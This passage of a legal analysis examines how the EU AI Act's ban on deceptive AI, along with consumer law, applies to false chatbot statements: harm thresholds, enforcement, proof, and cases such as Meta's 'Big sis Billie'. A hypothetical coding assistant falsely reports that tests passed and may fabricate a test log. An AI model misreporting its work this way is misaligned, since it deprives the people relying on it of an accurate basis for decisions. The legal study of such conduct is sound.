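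Experiments on persuasion can support an authority's case, but they often don't measure decisions. The GPT-4 experiment that Li and colleagues cite, for example, is evidence that a model can change people's opinions in a debate. It does not show that people would act on their new opinions, or that false claims caused the change. An authority investigating the bank would learn more from a test in which people chose between a fund and a savings account, and only the answer about the guarantee varied.

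### A coding assistant that skipped the tests

A developer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug in her company's payroll software and run the tests. The assistant changes the code and reports that all the tests passed, although it has not run any. She believes the report and releases the software that afternoon.

The false claim concerns the main information she needs, because a developer uses tests to judge how risky a release is. Without a true report, she can't properly choose between releasing the software and working on it further. The case for material distortion is strong if the company allows a release only after successful tests, but much weaker if her manager had ordered the release for that day whatever the results.

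Whether the lie changed her decision also depends on what the tests would have found. If the assistant had admitted that it had not run them, she would probably have run them herself. If they had failed, she would have held the software back, so the lie changed her decision. If they had passed, she would have released the same software perhaps an hour later, and it is hard to call that delay a material distortion. Even then, the assistant's tendency to invent test results might still be likely to distort other developers' decisions, and under the Commission's reading an authority could rely on that likelihood.

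The average person here is a developer who uses such tools, because those are the people the system affects. The provider will say professionals know that coding assistants make mistakes, and a careful one would have looked at the test log. This argument is stronger here than it would be against the bank's customer, because the developer has the knowledge and the means to check. If the log was one click away and plainly empty, an authority might well conclude that an average developer would have noticed.

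The argument is much weaker if the assistant also made up a log with plausible test names and running times. It is also weaker if the provider advertises the assistant as a tool that tests its own work, because developers then use it so that they don't have to repeat the tests. They would not learn from a general warning about mistakes that a report of completed tests might be made up.

The developer is acting for her company, so the UCPD would not protect her as a consumer. The AI Act is not limited to consumers, and it also covers harm to other people, such as employees whose wages the faulty software miscalculates.

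The result could be different if the company had let the assistant release software by itself. The assistant might then write the same false report but publish the code before anyone read it. The report would not have distorted anyone's decision to release the code, however much damage the code did. An authority would have to find another human decision that the assistant's false statements had influenced, such as the company's earlier choice to let it work unsupervised.

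## How serious and how foreseeable the harm must be

Suppose the assistant lied about the tests, but the payroll software works anyway. The lie may have changed the developer's decision, but nobody has lost anything. If the software pays 300 employees the wrong wages, an authority has to judge whether their losses are serious enough and whether the provider could have foreseen them. The AI Act defines neither "significant harm" nor "reasonably likely", so the European Commission had to work out most of the detail.

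### The kinds of harm

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm (paragraphs 86 to 90). According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Parliament added financial and economic harm during the negotiations on the Act. Without that addition, an authority could have acted for the bank's customer only if losing her savings had also damaged her health.

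Physical harm includes damage to property as well as injury, illness and death. If a chatbot wrongly tells a man that there are no pipes behind his kitchen wall, and he drills into one and floods the flat below, the Commission would class the damage as physical harm even though nobody was hurt.

Psychological harm affects mental health or emotional well-being. The Commission warns that it is harder to measure and can build up unnoticed over time. Its example is a companion app that imitates human speech and emotions, makes its users emotionally dependent, and may lead some of them towards suicide or harming others. Financial and economic harm includes losing money, losing access to financial services and economic instability. The Commission's example is a chatbot that sells fraudulent products.

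These harms often occur together, and the Commission wants authorities to consider them in combination. A customer who loses her savings because of a false answer may also sleep badly for months and fall ill, so an authority that counted only the money would underestimate the harm.

The ban also protects people other than the person deceived, such as a child whose father believes a model's false statement about fever medicine and gives him the wrong dose.

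Harm to society is less certain to count. The Commission mentions it as a possible addition to the other kinds of harm, so a chatbot that coarsens public debate without hurting anyone in particular is probably outside the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum makes a similar distinction in comparing the Act with the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts automated decisions that "significantly" affect people. In its view, profiling voters for political advertising could significantly affect them without causing significant harm.

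### What makes harm significant

Paragraph 91 explains "significant harm" as significant adverse impacts on people's health or on their financial and economic interests, which is nearly circular. Paragraph 92 is more useful, because the Commission lists what authorities could take into account:

- Severity: how bad the harm is, judged by its objective and observable effects, including several kinds of harm together.
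- Context and accumulation: the situation before the harm, and the combined effect of several actions.
- Scale and intensity: how far the harm extends, how many people it affects and how strongly.
- Vulnerability: whether it affects people such as children, the elderly or people with disabilities, for whom a lesser harm may already be significant.
- Duration and reversibility: lasting or irreversible harm typically qualifies, while brief and reversible effects may not, unless they occur often.

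The Commission derives this list by analogy from other EU laws, and the two judgments it cites are about nature conservation. *Waddenvereniging* (2004) concerned mechanical cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, and *Sweetman* (2013) concerned a road that would have permanently destroyed part of a protected limestone pavement in Ireland. This origin helps explain why the list gives so much weight to whether harm accumulates and whether it can be undone.

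The Commission also gives examples of cases that meet the harm requirement and cases that do not. Some come from its discussion of Article 5(1)(b), the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, but it interprets harm the same way for both bans.

| Kind of harm | Significant, or potentially so | Probably not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Death, injury, a serious effect on health, destruction of property | Bruises, temporary discomfort |
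| Psychological | Dependence on a companion app that may lead to suicidal behaviour | Stress from giving up smoking with a chatbot's help |
| Financial | Older people losing savings or going into debt through deceptive investment schemes | No example |

The gap in the table matters for false statements because they often cost people only money. An authority must decide for itself which financial losses are as minor as a bruise. It could sensibly ask whether the loss changes how the person lives. The customer who kept an 1,800-euro sofa because the shop's chatbot denied her right to return it has lost very little if she is well off and likes the sofa. If she needed the money for rent and had to borrow it, the same false answer has done her serious harm. The harm would be less serious if the shop refunded her as soon as she complained, because it would then be brief and reversible.

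The ban covers some companion apps but not others. The Commission accepts a companion app that seems human and keeps its users interested, as long as it does not deceive or manipulate them in a way that is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. So an authority cannot infer harm just because people enjoy talking to the app or use it a lot.

In the more surprising smoking example, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit, and the Commission regards their discomfort as temporary, unavoidable and outweighed by the health benefit. The same reasoning could exempt a well-meant lie from the ban. If a chatbot falsely told a smoker that his cough was an early sign of lung damage, and he quit as a result, it would have deceived him and changed his decision, but it would probably have done him no significant harm. That would change if he spent the following months convinced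 he was dying. The Commission also says that its smoking chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence people beyond promoting healthy habits, so a provider could not use the example to excuse a lie that also sold nicotine patches.

### Forty euros, 500,000 times

Suppose an energy company owes each customer a refund of 40 euros if they apply by 31 May. The company deliberately puts the wrong date into its chatbot's system prompt, and the chatbot tells customers that they have until 30 June. As a result, 500,000 customers apply too late, and the company keeps 20 million euros. The company clearly used a deceptive technique that changed its customers' decisions, so whether it has breached Article 5(1)(a) depends on whether the harm is significant.

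There is a good case for adding the losses together. The Act refers to significant harm to a "group of persons", and a group that has lost 20 million euros has suffered a large loss. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant (paragraph 92) and asks for a comprehensive approach that includes indirect and systemic effects (paragraph 93). Also, few people will go to court over 40 euros, so a company that takes a little from everyone is the kind that a public authority most needs to stop.

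The obstacle is paragraph 91, where the Commission writes that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". This most naturally means that each victim's harm must be significant, and losing 40 euros is not a significant harm for most people. An authority could reply that "in each case" refers to each investigation, and that "individual effects" are the particular effects of a system, regardless of who bears them. That reading is possible, but the sentence would then add almost nothing to the requirement of significant harm.

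Adding up small losses would also make the threshold depend largely on how popular a chatbot is. A provider with 100 million users would reach the same 20 million euros if a false answer cost each of them 20 cents. Almost any deception by a widely used chatbot would then count as causing significant harm, while a small firm could take 40 euros from each of its 200 customers and stay far below the threshold.

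The conservation cases do not help the authority much either. The law behind them counts the combined effect of several projects on one protected site. The closest equivalent is several harms to one person, such as a customer who loses 40 euros a month for a year, or 480 euros in total. The 500,000 customers are more like 500,000 sites, each slightly damaged. Recital 29 of the Act also mentions harms that accumulate over time, but not adding them up across people.

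The stricter reading is therefore the better account of the Commission's position, but the number of victims can still matter under it. If each customer had lost 900 euros, reasonable people could disagree about whether the harm was significant, and the number of households affected, half a million, might settle the matter. Having more victims also makes it more likely that some of them suffer badly. Suppose that one customer in a thousand has so little money to spare that losing 40 euros leads to an unpaid bill, bank charges and a disconnected supply. Then 500 people have a serious problem, and a company with half a million customers can hardly claim that it did not expect some of them to be poor.

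An authority would have a stronger case if it relied on those 500 people rather than on the 20 million euros. It would need evidence that such customers exist and that the refund mattered to them, which takes more work than calculating the total loss. If it found none, the ban would probably not apply, although the company could still be liable under consumer law, which does not require significant harm.

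### What "reasonably likely" means

The Commission gives no percentage for how probable harm must be to count as "reasonably likely". In paragraph 94, it uses the phrase to ask whether there is a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. It considers it particularly relevant whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took appropriate measures against it. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the causal link is in effect a fifth condition of the ban, because the Commission lists only four conditions but analyses the link separately.

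How likely the harm is depends on whether an authority looks at the risk to one user or to all users together. A health chatbot might have a million users, each with a one in 100,000 chance of getting a dangerous false answer, following it and ending up in hospital. Harm to any particular user is very unlikely, but ten users would be expected to end up in hospital. If the cases are independent, the chance that nobody gets hurt is only about one in 22,000.

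The Commission seems to have all users in mind, since it asks in its example of a well-being chatbot whether one can expect "certain users" to follow the advice. This makes sense for a law that works like product law. The low risk on any one journey would not excuse a car whose brakes fail once in 100,000 journeys. But with enough users, harm to someone is almost always likely, so the phrase would exclude very few popular chatbots from the ban if it were only about probability. Whether a system is lawful then depends mostly on foreseeability and safeguards.

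The harms a provider can foresee change as evidence accumulates. In *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026) count at least ten known US lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, by the end of 2025. The cases involve six adults and four minors, seven of whom died by suicide. The plaintiffs in the OpenAI cases claim that the outcomes were predictable. The three psychiatrists are outspoken critics of the industry, and an allegation in a lawsuit does not prove that a chatbot caused a death. Even so, a company that releases a companion chatbot in 2026 would struggle to convince an authority that it was unaware of the danger.

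The Commission adds that an AI system's opacity may affect the conclusion about the causal link, but does not explain in which direction. A provider could argue that nobody can trace the harm to its model if nobody understands how the model produced its answer. An authority could reply that a company should not benefit from selling a product it does not understand. The authority has the better argument when the false answer is on record, because it can then judge what a person who believed the answer was likely to do, and it does not need to know how the model produced the answer to do so.

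### Preventive measures and outside events

In paragraph 95, the European Commission encourages providers and deployers to take measures of three kinds:

- Transparency and individual autonomy: disclosing how the system works, what it can do and where it fails, giving people the information they need to decide, and building in user control and safeguards against deception.
- Compliance with other laws, which in many cases reduces the risk of harm and indicates that the practice is not deceptive.
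- State-of-the-art practice and industry standards for developing and using AI safely and ethically.

The list is partly circular, because the measures for avoiding a ban on deception include avoiding deceptive practices. But a careful company can still act on it. The bank could test its chatbot on questions about the deposit guarantee, make it look up each product before answering, link to the fund's information sheet and pass doubtful cases to an employee. If it also followed the existing rules on selling investments, it could use that as evidence in its favour. None of this would help much if the bank had seen the chatbot give false answers in its own tests and launched it anyway.

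Under paragraph 96, an authority should disregard harm caused by factors outside the system that the provider or deployer could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in his personal life that are unrelated to his use of the system and unknown to the provider.

An outside cause does not by itself exclude a harm from the ban. When the bond fund loses value because interest rates rise, the cause lies outside the chatbot, but the customer asked about the guarantee because of that risk, so the bank cannot call the loss unforeseeable. But if a burglar steals her passwords and empties the fund, the chatbot's answer has little to do with her loss, even though she would not have had the fund without that answer.

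The example of depression also has limits. If a man has written to a companion chatbot every night about his divorce and his despair, the chatbot's provider can no longer say that his troubles were external to the system, because they are in the conversation and the provider can design the system to respond to them.

### The well-being chatbot and the question of a defence

The Commission combines these ideas in paragraph 84, in its example of the well-being chatbot that leads users into excessive sport. One can reasonably expect some users to follow the chatbot's advice and suffer, for instance, a heart attack. The Commission writes that the chatbot's capacity to distort behaviour in a significantly harmful way, together with the lack of appropriate preventive measures, "suffices" for the ban to apply.

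"Suffices" does not strictly mean that a provider with appropriate measures is safe. But the Commission also mentions such measures when it explains foreseeability and when it sets out its exception for incidental manipulation, so a provider could reasonably conclude that good safeguards will protect it. However, Article 5(1)(a) does not mention safeguards, unlike the two bans added in 2026.

A provider's safeguards are often evidence of how dangerous its system is. If its filters reliably block dangerous advice, the system is not reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and the ban, as worded, does not apply.

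The difficult case is when good safeguards fail. Suppose a provider tested its chatbot for months, blocked extreme training plans and advised users with heart conditions to see a doctor. The chatbot nevertheless persuades a runner that thirst is a sign of weakness, and he collapses and dies. If the ban's other conditions are met, the Act requires only that the system caused significant harm, which it did. The phrase "reasonably likely" cannot help the provider, because it extends the ban to harm that has not happened yet and does not limit it where harm has occurred. The provider also cannot blame outside events, because the false advice came from its own system. The provider could escape the ban only through a defence that the Commission has added.

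The defence can be partly justified. The Act's heaviest fines would be a harsh response to an accident that a careful company could not have prevented, and companies would have less reason to invest in safety if it made no legal difference. But a court could reach a fair result without adding to the text. It could treat the system as prohibited but refuse a fine because the provider was not at fault, as the Court of Justice's approach in data protection law suggests. The provider would still have to correct or withdraw the chatbot. This approach fits the wording better and protects the next runner. In practice, both approaches would soon lead to the same result, because after the first death the provider knows about the gap, and measures that leave it open are no longer appropriate.

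The word "capable" is also a problem, because almost any chatbot is capable of giving someone fatal advice. If capability and weak safeguards were enough, the Commission would have replaced "reasonably likely" with a much lower threshold. It probably did not mean to, since its example already assumes that some users will follow the advice. An authority that relied only on the sentence about capability would have a weak case in court.

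### A death on the way to a meeting

Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) describes the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot made by Meta. The chatbot repeatedly told him that it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. In March 2025, he set out to visit. He was hurrying through the dark with a suitcase to catch a train when he fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died after three days on life support.

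This happened in the United States, and the EU's AI Act did not govern it. But the facts make a good test of the conditions, and they are well documented, partly because his family gave Reuters the transcripts. Suppose the same thing had happened to a user in Belgium in the same month, when the ban already applied.

Wongbandue's decision is the easiest part to establish. He travelled because he believed that a woman was waiting for him, and would have had no reason to go if the chatbot had told him the truth. Meta could argue that an average user would not have believed the chatbot. Reuters reports that chats began with a disclaimer that information might be inaccurate, and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident database, *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), mentions a small notice about AI next to a blue check mark. But a warning about inaccurate information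 does not tell a user that he is writing to a chatbot, and the chatbot contradicted any notice that it was AI whenever it insisted that it was real.

He was also more vulnerable than the average user. He had struggled with cognitive difficulties since a stroke at 68, according to Harrison Dupré in *Man Falls in Love With an AI Chatbot*. The Commission allows authorities to consider the individual when the deception is highly personal, as it was here. An authority might also consider Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability. But the Commission reserves that provision for systems that target such people or aim to exploit their weakness, and gives Article 5(1)(a) precedence where the deception would also work on others. Nothing in Reuters' account suggests that the chatbot targeted him because of his stroke.

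Causation has two stages. The first link, between the false statements and the journey, is strong. IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* reports that his daughter pleaded with him to stay at home, and Meta could argue that he chose freely to go despite his family's advice. But the chatbot had convinced him that the woman was real, so he probably thought his family was mistaken, and their failure to persuade him shows how strong the deception was.

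The link between the journey and his death is more open to dispute, because he died from a fall. He had travelled about two miles, according to the Reuters passage in FlowingData's *chasing a fictitious chatbot* (2025), and a man of his age could have fallen on the way to the supermarket. He would not have been there without the invitation, but that would also be true if lightning had struck him at the same spot, and few people would then hold the chatbot responsible. The AI-generated summaries in the OECD's entry describe the harm as direct in some places and indirect in others, and they do not apply the AI Act's test.

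Under paragraph 96, the accident would break the link only if it was external to the system and Meta could neither control nor reasonably foresee it. The fall was certainly external. Whether it was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. Nobody could have predicted a fall beside that particular car park, but it is easy to predict that some frail or confused people will get hurt if a chatbot talks them into hurrying across an unfamiliar place at night. An authority should use the broader description, because a company designing a product has to consider kinds of accident and can never know the details in advance. Falling in the dark is one of the dangers of such a journey, unlike being struck by lightning.

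Meta was well placed to foresee the danger. It offered its chatbots to the general public from the age of 13, so it had to expect that some users would have impaired judgement. Reuters found no restriction in Meta's internal chatbot standards, which were more than 200 pages long, on claiming to be a real person or proposing a meeting. The standards also did not require accurate advice, and allowed a chatbot to tell someone that late-stage colon cancer is typically treated with healing crystals. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, but declined to comment on the death or explain why it let chatbots tell users that they were real.

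444's *Zuckerberg jóváhagyta, hogy kiskorúak is beszélhessenek szexbotokkal* (2026), in Hungarian, describes court documents from a New Mexico case which indicate that Meta's safety staff worried about romantic chatbots in early 2024. This evidence is limited because the warnings the article quotes are mainly about minors, and Meta says the state selected the documents misleadingly. The documents show that people at the company regarded romantic chatbots as risky, but not that anyone had thought of a case like that of the old man who packed a suitcase.

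The lack of safeguards would probably count most heavily against the provider. It could have stopped the chatbot from claiming to be human and from giving out addresses for meetings. Neither measure needs advanced technology, and neither would have spoiled the product for people who knew they were talking to a machine. If a provider had taken both measures and they had failed once, the case would look more like that of the runner.

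So the condition on harm would probably have been met, though the provider's best argument would be that an accident caused the death. The authority could avoid that argument because the ban also covers harm that is reasonably likely. Without settling what caused this death, it could argue that a chatbot that invites confused people to invented addresses at night is likely to get somebody seriously hurt eventually.

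That matters for cases where the harm is less serious. NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter in California. In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT told her that she would meet her soulmate from earlier lives near a beach on 27 April, just before sunset, and described what the person would be wearing. She asked several times whether this was real, and it always said yes. She went, but nobody came. ChatGPT then sent her to a second meeting at a bookstore, where nobody came either.

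Small's decisions changed as clearly as Wongbandue's. At the height of the episode she spent at least ten hours a day talking to the chatbot, and she ended up hurt and angry. That is psychological harm, but it is doubtful whether it was significant. The episode lasted about two months, she got out of it herself, and NPR does not report a lasting illness. An authority that looked only at what happened to her would probably find the harm too small. It could reach a different conclusion if it considered what such a chatbot was likely to do to users who were lonelier or less able to recover, but it would need evidence that the chatbot treated other people the same way.

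## Who would enforce the ban, and how a false statement would be proved

An authority would need the provider's records to find out whether ChatGPT had sent people other than Micky Small to meet imaginary soulmates. Which authority can demand those records depends on who built the chatbot and the model behind it.

### The AI Office or a national authority

By default, each member state enforces the ban through the market surveillance authorities it designates to check whether products comply with EU law. According to the European Commission, these authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the ban for the EU's own institutions.

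The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, makes a large exception. Article 75(1) of the AI Act now gives the AI Office, a department of the Commission, exclusive competence over two kinds of AI system:

- systems based on a general-purpose AI model, if the same company or group developed both the model and the system;
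- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, or are themselves one.

ChatGPT is the first kind, because OpenAI develops both the chatbot and its models. For the second kind, PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) names Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google Search, among others.

National authorities remain responsible for some systems of the first kind. These are AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, and some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The AI Office is therefore responsible for a general assistant that answers a health question, but not for a symptom checker that counts as a medical device.

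The AI Office supervises the providers of these systems, but it supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. One false answer can therefore involve two authorities. Suppose the bank rents a finished assistant from the company that trained the model, and instructs it to say that the bond fund is guaranteed. The AI Office supervises the company, and a national authority supervises the bank, which is more likely to be the offender. If a software firm built the chatbot on another company's model, the national authority usually supervises both the firm and the bank.

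A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must reply within four months, saying either that it intends to act or why it will not.

### When enforcement began

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but its enforcement dates seem to conflict. The penalties for breaching Article 5 took effect on 2 August 2025. IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels*, citing the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, reports that authorities gained the power to enforce the prohibitions on 2 August 2026.

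Both dates are correct, because the chapters of the AI Act began to apply at different times. The chapter on penalties applied from August 2025. The chapter on market surveillance, which contains the investigative powers and the right to complain, applied from the Act's general date, 2 August 2026. The provisions on fines therefore applied for a year before the procedure that leads to them.

The amendment took effect a few days before that procedure did. It was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). But the new Article 75 belongs to the chapter on market surveillance, so Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the AI Office's exclusive competence from 2 August.

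These dates affect whether a provider can be fined for older conversations. If a chatbot deceived someone in March 2025, the ban applied but the Act's fines did not, and an authority could hardly impose one retroactively. If it did so in March 2026, the fines already existed, so an authority could probably pursue the case now, although the provider might object that nobody could have enforced the ban at the time. The AI Office has five years to act from the date of the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the date it ends.

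### The fines

A company that breaches Article 5 risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could have to pay 700 million.

For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of 40 million euros risks at most 2.8 million. The 2026 amendment extended this relief to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps, but not for fines under Article 5. A small mid-cap with a turnover of 100 million euros still risks up to 35 million for a prohibited practice.

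Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 3 percent, but that is the limit for most other breaches. A provider supervised by the AI Office could try to claim this lower limit. Article 75c(4), which the European Parliament and Council of the EU added in 2026, applies it to infringements of "any applicable provision" of the Act, which taken literally includes Article 5. But the same paragraph refers to Article 99(3), which sets the higher limit and concerns only Article 5. That reference would be pointless if the lower limit applied to everything, so the "any applicable provision" clause more likely sets a limit for duties that had none.

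An order to change or withdraw a chatbot may hurt a company more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security, expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. If a company ignores such an order, the AI Office can impose further payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

### One complaint from filing to decision

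Suppose the woman with the changing mole had booked a doctor's appointment but cancelled it after the assistant told her the change was normal. Four months later, a doctor found skin cancer. The assistant's provider also developed the model, so her complaint should go to the AI Office.

Under Article 85 (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 85*), anyone with grounds to consider that somebody has infringed the Act can complain, so her doctor or a consumer organisation could complain too. For systems under the AI Office, they can use the online form described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. She must give her name and contact details, say in which country the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement. She can write in any official EU language and attach documents, such as screenshots of the conversation and the cancelled appointment.

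She then receives a reference number. If the complaint is outside the AI Office's remit, the office tells her and, with her consent, may pass the complaint to a national authority. An engineer at the company who had seen the assistant fail internal tests could use a separate whistleblower tool, which accepts anonymous reports.

Article 85 requires authorities to take complaints into account in their work, but it doesn't entitle the complainant to an investigation or a decision. If the AI Office takes up the case, it can first ask the provider for information informally. The provider may decline to answer, but any answer it gives must be correct. The AI Office can also demand information by formal decision. Once it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open an investigation, and it must notify the provider when it does. It can then inspect the provider's premises in the Union,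 copy records and question staff.

Before finding a breach, the AI Office must send the provider its preliminary findings and respect its right to defend itself, including access to the file. The provider may offer to retrain the assistant and send users with such symptoms to a doctor. The AI Office can make these commitments binding and end the case without deciding whether the false reassurance was a deceptive technique. Otherwise it either closes the case or finds a breach, in which case it orders corrective measures and may impose a fine. The provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

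The woman receives none of this money, because fines that the AI Office imposes go into the EU budget. She would have to seek compensation under other laws.

By early October 2026, authorities had held these powers for about two months, too short a time to develop a settled practice on chatbot statements. If a national authority had sent the AI Office a request on the first day, the Office would have until 2 December to reply. The AI Office must publish its final decisions and any binding commitments, with the names of the parties, but it does not have to publish complaints. The first public case may therefore appear long after the first complaint.

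Until then, companies have to rely on official examples. The Bundesnetzagentur, for instance, lists chatbots that encourage users to harm themselves as a case of harmful manipulation or deception. This example is of limited help with false statements, because a chatbot can encourage self-harm without saying anything untrue.

### What the authority has to prove

The burden of proof lies with the authority, since nothing in Article 5 presumes that a false answer is deceptive. It needs evidence for each of the ban's four conditions:

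| Condition | What the authority must show | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Release or use | The company placed the chatbot on the EU market, put it into service or used it | Website, contracts, terms of use |
| Deceptive technique | The chatbot gave a false or misleading answer, and the answer reflects how the system is set up or disposed to behave | Conversation logs, system prompt, training goals, repeated tests |
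| Material distortion | The answer changed an important decision, or was likely to | The user's messages and later actions, experiments with other users |
| Significant harm | Serious harm resulted, or was reasonably likely | Medical or bank records, earlier complaints, incident reports, the provider's risk assessments |

The authority must also connect the technique to the decision and the decision to the harm. The European Commission asks only for a "plausible" causal link, but a court reviewing a fine of several hundred million euros would probably examine that link closely. In the woman's case, the cancelled appointment is good evidence of a changed decision, especially if she cancelled minutes after the conversation. To show harm, the authority needs a medical opinion on whether the four-month delay made her illness worse or her treatment harder. The cancer diagnosis alone is not enough,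 because the assistant did not cause the cancer. If the experts cannot tell whether the delay harmed her, the authority can still argue that telling people to ignore a changing mole is reasonably likely to harm some of them seriously.

On the Commission's reading, the authority does not have to show that the model knew the truth, because the effect of deceiving people can replace an intention to deceive them. The authority therefore does not need to establish what the model held true in a particular conversation, which is difficult. Evidence of this would still make it harder for the provider to blame an ordinary medical error. A court might read "purposefully" more strictly than the Commission does, so a careful authority would also look for internal messages that show what the company wanted.

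### Finding the records

The authority may struggle to obtain some of this evidence. The Act requires technical documentation and automatic logs for high-risk AI systems, but these duties will not apply before December 2027. Providers of general-purpose AI models have had to keep technical documentation since August 2025, but it does not record what a model told a particular user. The duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems and the most advanced general-purpose models. None of these duties requires the company behind a general chatbot to keep its conversations, so the authority may depend on whatever the company has chosen to store.

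The AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents, but the order cannot recover a conversation the company has already deleted. A user who wants to complain should therefore save the whole conversation. A screenshot of the false answer alone would not show whether she had asked the assistant to play a role, or whether it had advised her to see a doctor two messages earlier.

The authority also needs to know which version of the system gave the answer, because if the company has since updated the model, testing the current version proves little about the old one. The AI Office can order a company to explain its AI systems and provide access to them, and can appoint outside experts. Verdict reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports both the AI Office and the national authorities.

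With access to the right version of the model, the authority can repeat the question, but it has to ask enough times to catch an occasional false answer. Suppose the assistant falsely reassures 5 percent of frightened users with a changing mole. If the authority asks 20 times, it has a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of seeing only correct answers and wrongly dismissing the reported error as a freak event. With 100 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.6 percent. The authority should also vary the wording, because a model may fail only with some phrasings.

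The company's records can show how many people the problem affects. If its logs contain 300 similar conversations, with false reassurance in 40 of them, the authority no longer has to rely on one woman's story. It would still have to check how the company chose the 300. Searching only for conversations that ended in a complaint would exaggerate the problem, and searching for the word "melanoma" would miss users who did not know the term.

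### Do published deception rates help the provider?

Some developers publish figures on how often their models lie in tests, as Meta did for its programming model. A provider could present such figures as evidence that it was diligent, because it looked for the problem and warned the public. The Commission recommends both testing and openness about a system's limits.

An authority could use the same figures against the provider. If a company reports that its assistant gives false reassurance in 8 percent of test conversations about serious symptoms, it cannot later claim that the woman's case was unforeseeable. The figure also suggests that the assistant has a stable tendency to reassure users falsely, which makes it harder to dismiss her answer as an isolated error.

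The provider's response to the test matters most. If it measured 8 percent, changed the training, measured 0.5 percent and then released the assistant with a referral to a doctor, the figures support its defence. If it released the assistant at 8 percent without further measures, that figure is some of the best evidence against it. A rate of 8 percent also looks worse if similar assistants achieve 1 percent.

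The type of test also affects how much a figure proves. A general score from situations designed to invite lying is weak evidence about whether an assistant misleads people about skin moles, and it doesn't show whether users act on the lies and come to harm. A test with realistic health questions would be much stronger evidence for either side.

Companies that stop publishing test results, or even stop testing, to avoid creating evidence for the authorities protect themselves less than they might expect. The AI Office can demand unpublished results, and a company that never tested cannot rely on its ignorance. A provider that finds a problem and fixes it is therefore usually better off with the test on record.

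## Other EU rules that reach false statements by AI

Other EU rules cover false statements that the ban does not. For example, the energy company that cost 500,000 customers 40 euros each may fall outside Article 5(1)(a), but consumer law still applies to it. The European Commission points out that an answer covered by the ban can also lead to proceedings under these other rules. Most of them require neither serious harm nor an intention to deceive, but each applies only to certain companies, subjects or kinds of damage.

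### One wrong answer to one consumer

A trader breaches the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) by giving consumers false information about, for example, a product's risks, its price or their rights, if this is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase or contract. The Commission notes in paragraph 136 of the Guidelines that the harm need not be significant.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015) shows how little the directive requires. In 2010, Mr Szabó wanted to leave his cable television provider, UPC, and asked which period his latest annual bill covered. UPC told him that it ran until 10 February 2011, so he cancelled his contract from that day. The correct date was 10 January, but someone had mistyped the month. UPC then charged him 5,243 forints, roughly 20 euros, for the extra weeks, although he was also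 paying a new provider by then.

The Hungarian consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints. A Budapest court cancelled the fine because UPC had made an isolated clerical error and had not meant to mislead anyone. The Hungarian Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether false information given to a single consumer can be a misleading commercial practice at all. The Court of Justice said that it can, and rejected UPC's excuses one by one:

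- One consumer is enough. The directive sets no minimum number, and a consumer would find it extremely difficult to prove that the company had misled others too.
- The company's intention is irrelevant, and an authority does not have to prove negligence either.
- It does not matter that the extra cost was insignificant.
- It does not matter that Szabó could have found the correct date himself.

A provider accused under Article 5(1)(a) would probably make much the same excuses for its chatbot, and they might succeed there, but they hardly help under the UCPD. The bank's false answer about its fund would breach the directive whether the chatbot lied, flattered the customer or hallucinated. The furniture shop would also breach it in all three versions of the refund example, including the one where the manager honestly misunderstood the law.

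This is strict, and Lexgo reports that the Advocate General who advised the Court had taken a different view. A chatbot that answers a million questions a year will sometimes be wrong, however careful the company is. The Court addressed this problem through the penalty, which must be proportionate. In setting it, an authority can consider how often the company misled people, whether it did so on purpose and how much harm it caused. A bank that corrects a rare error and compensates the customer might therefore pay very little.

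National authorities can enforce the directive. Consumer organisations and competitors can also take action under it, in court or before an authority, depending on national law. Since 2022, consumers have had a right to remedies such as compensation or ending the contract. EU financial law also requires investment firms to give clients information that is fair, clear and not misleading.

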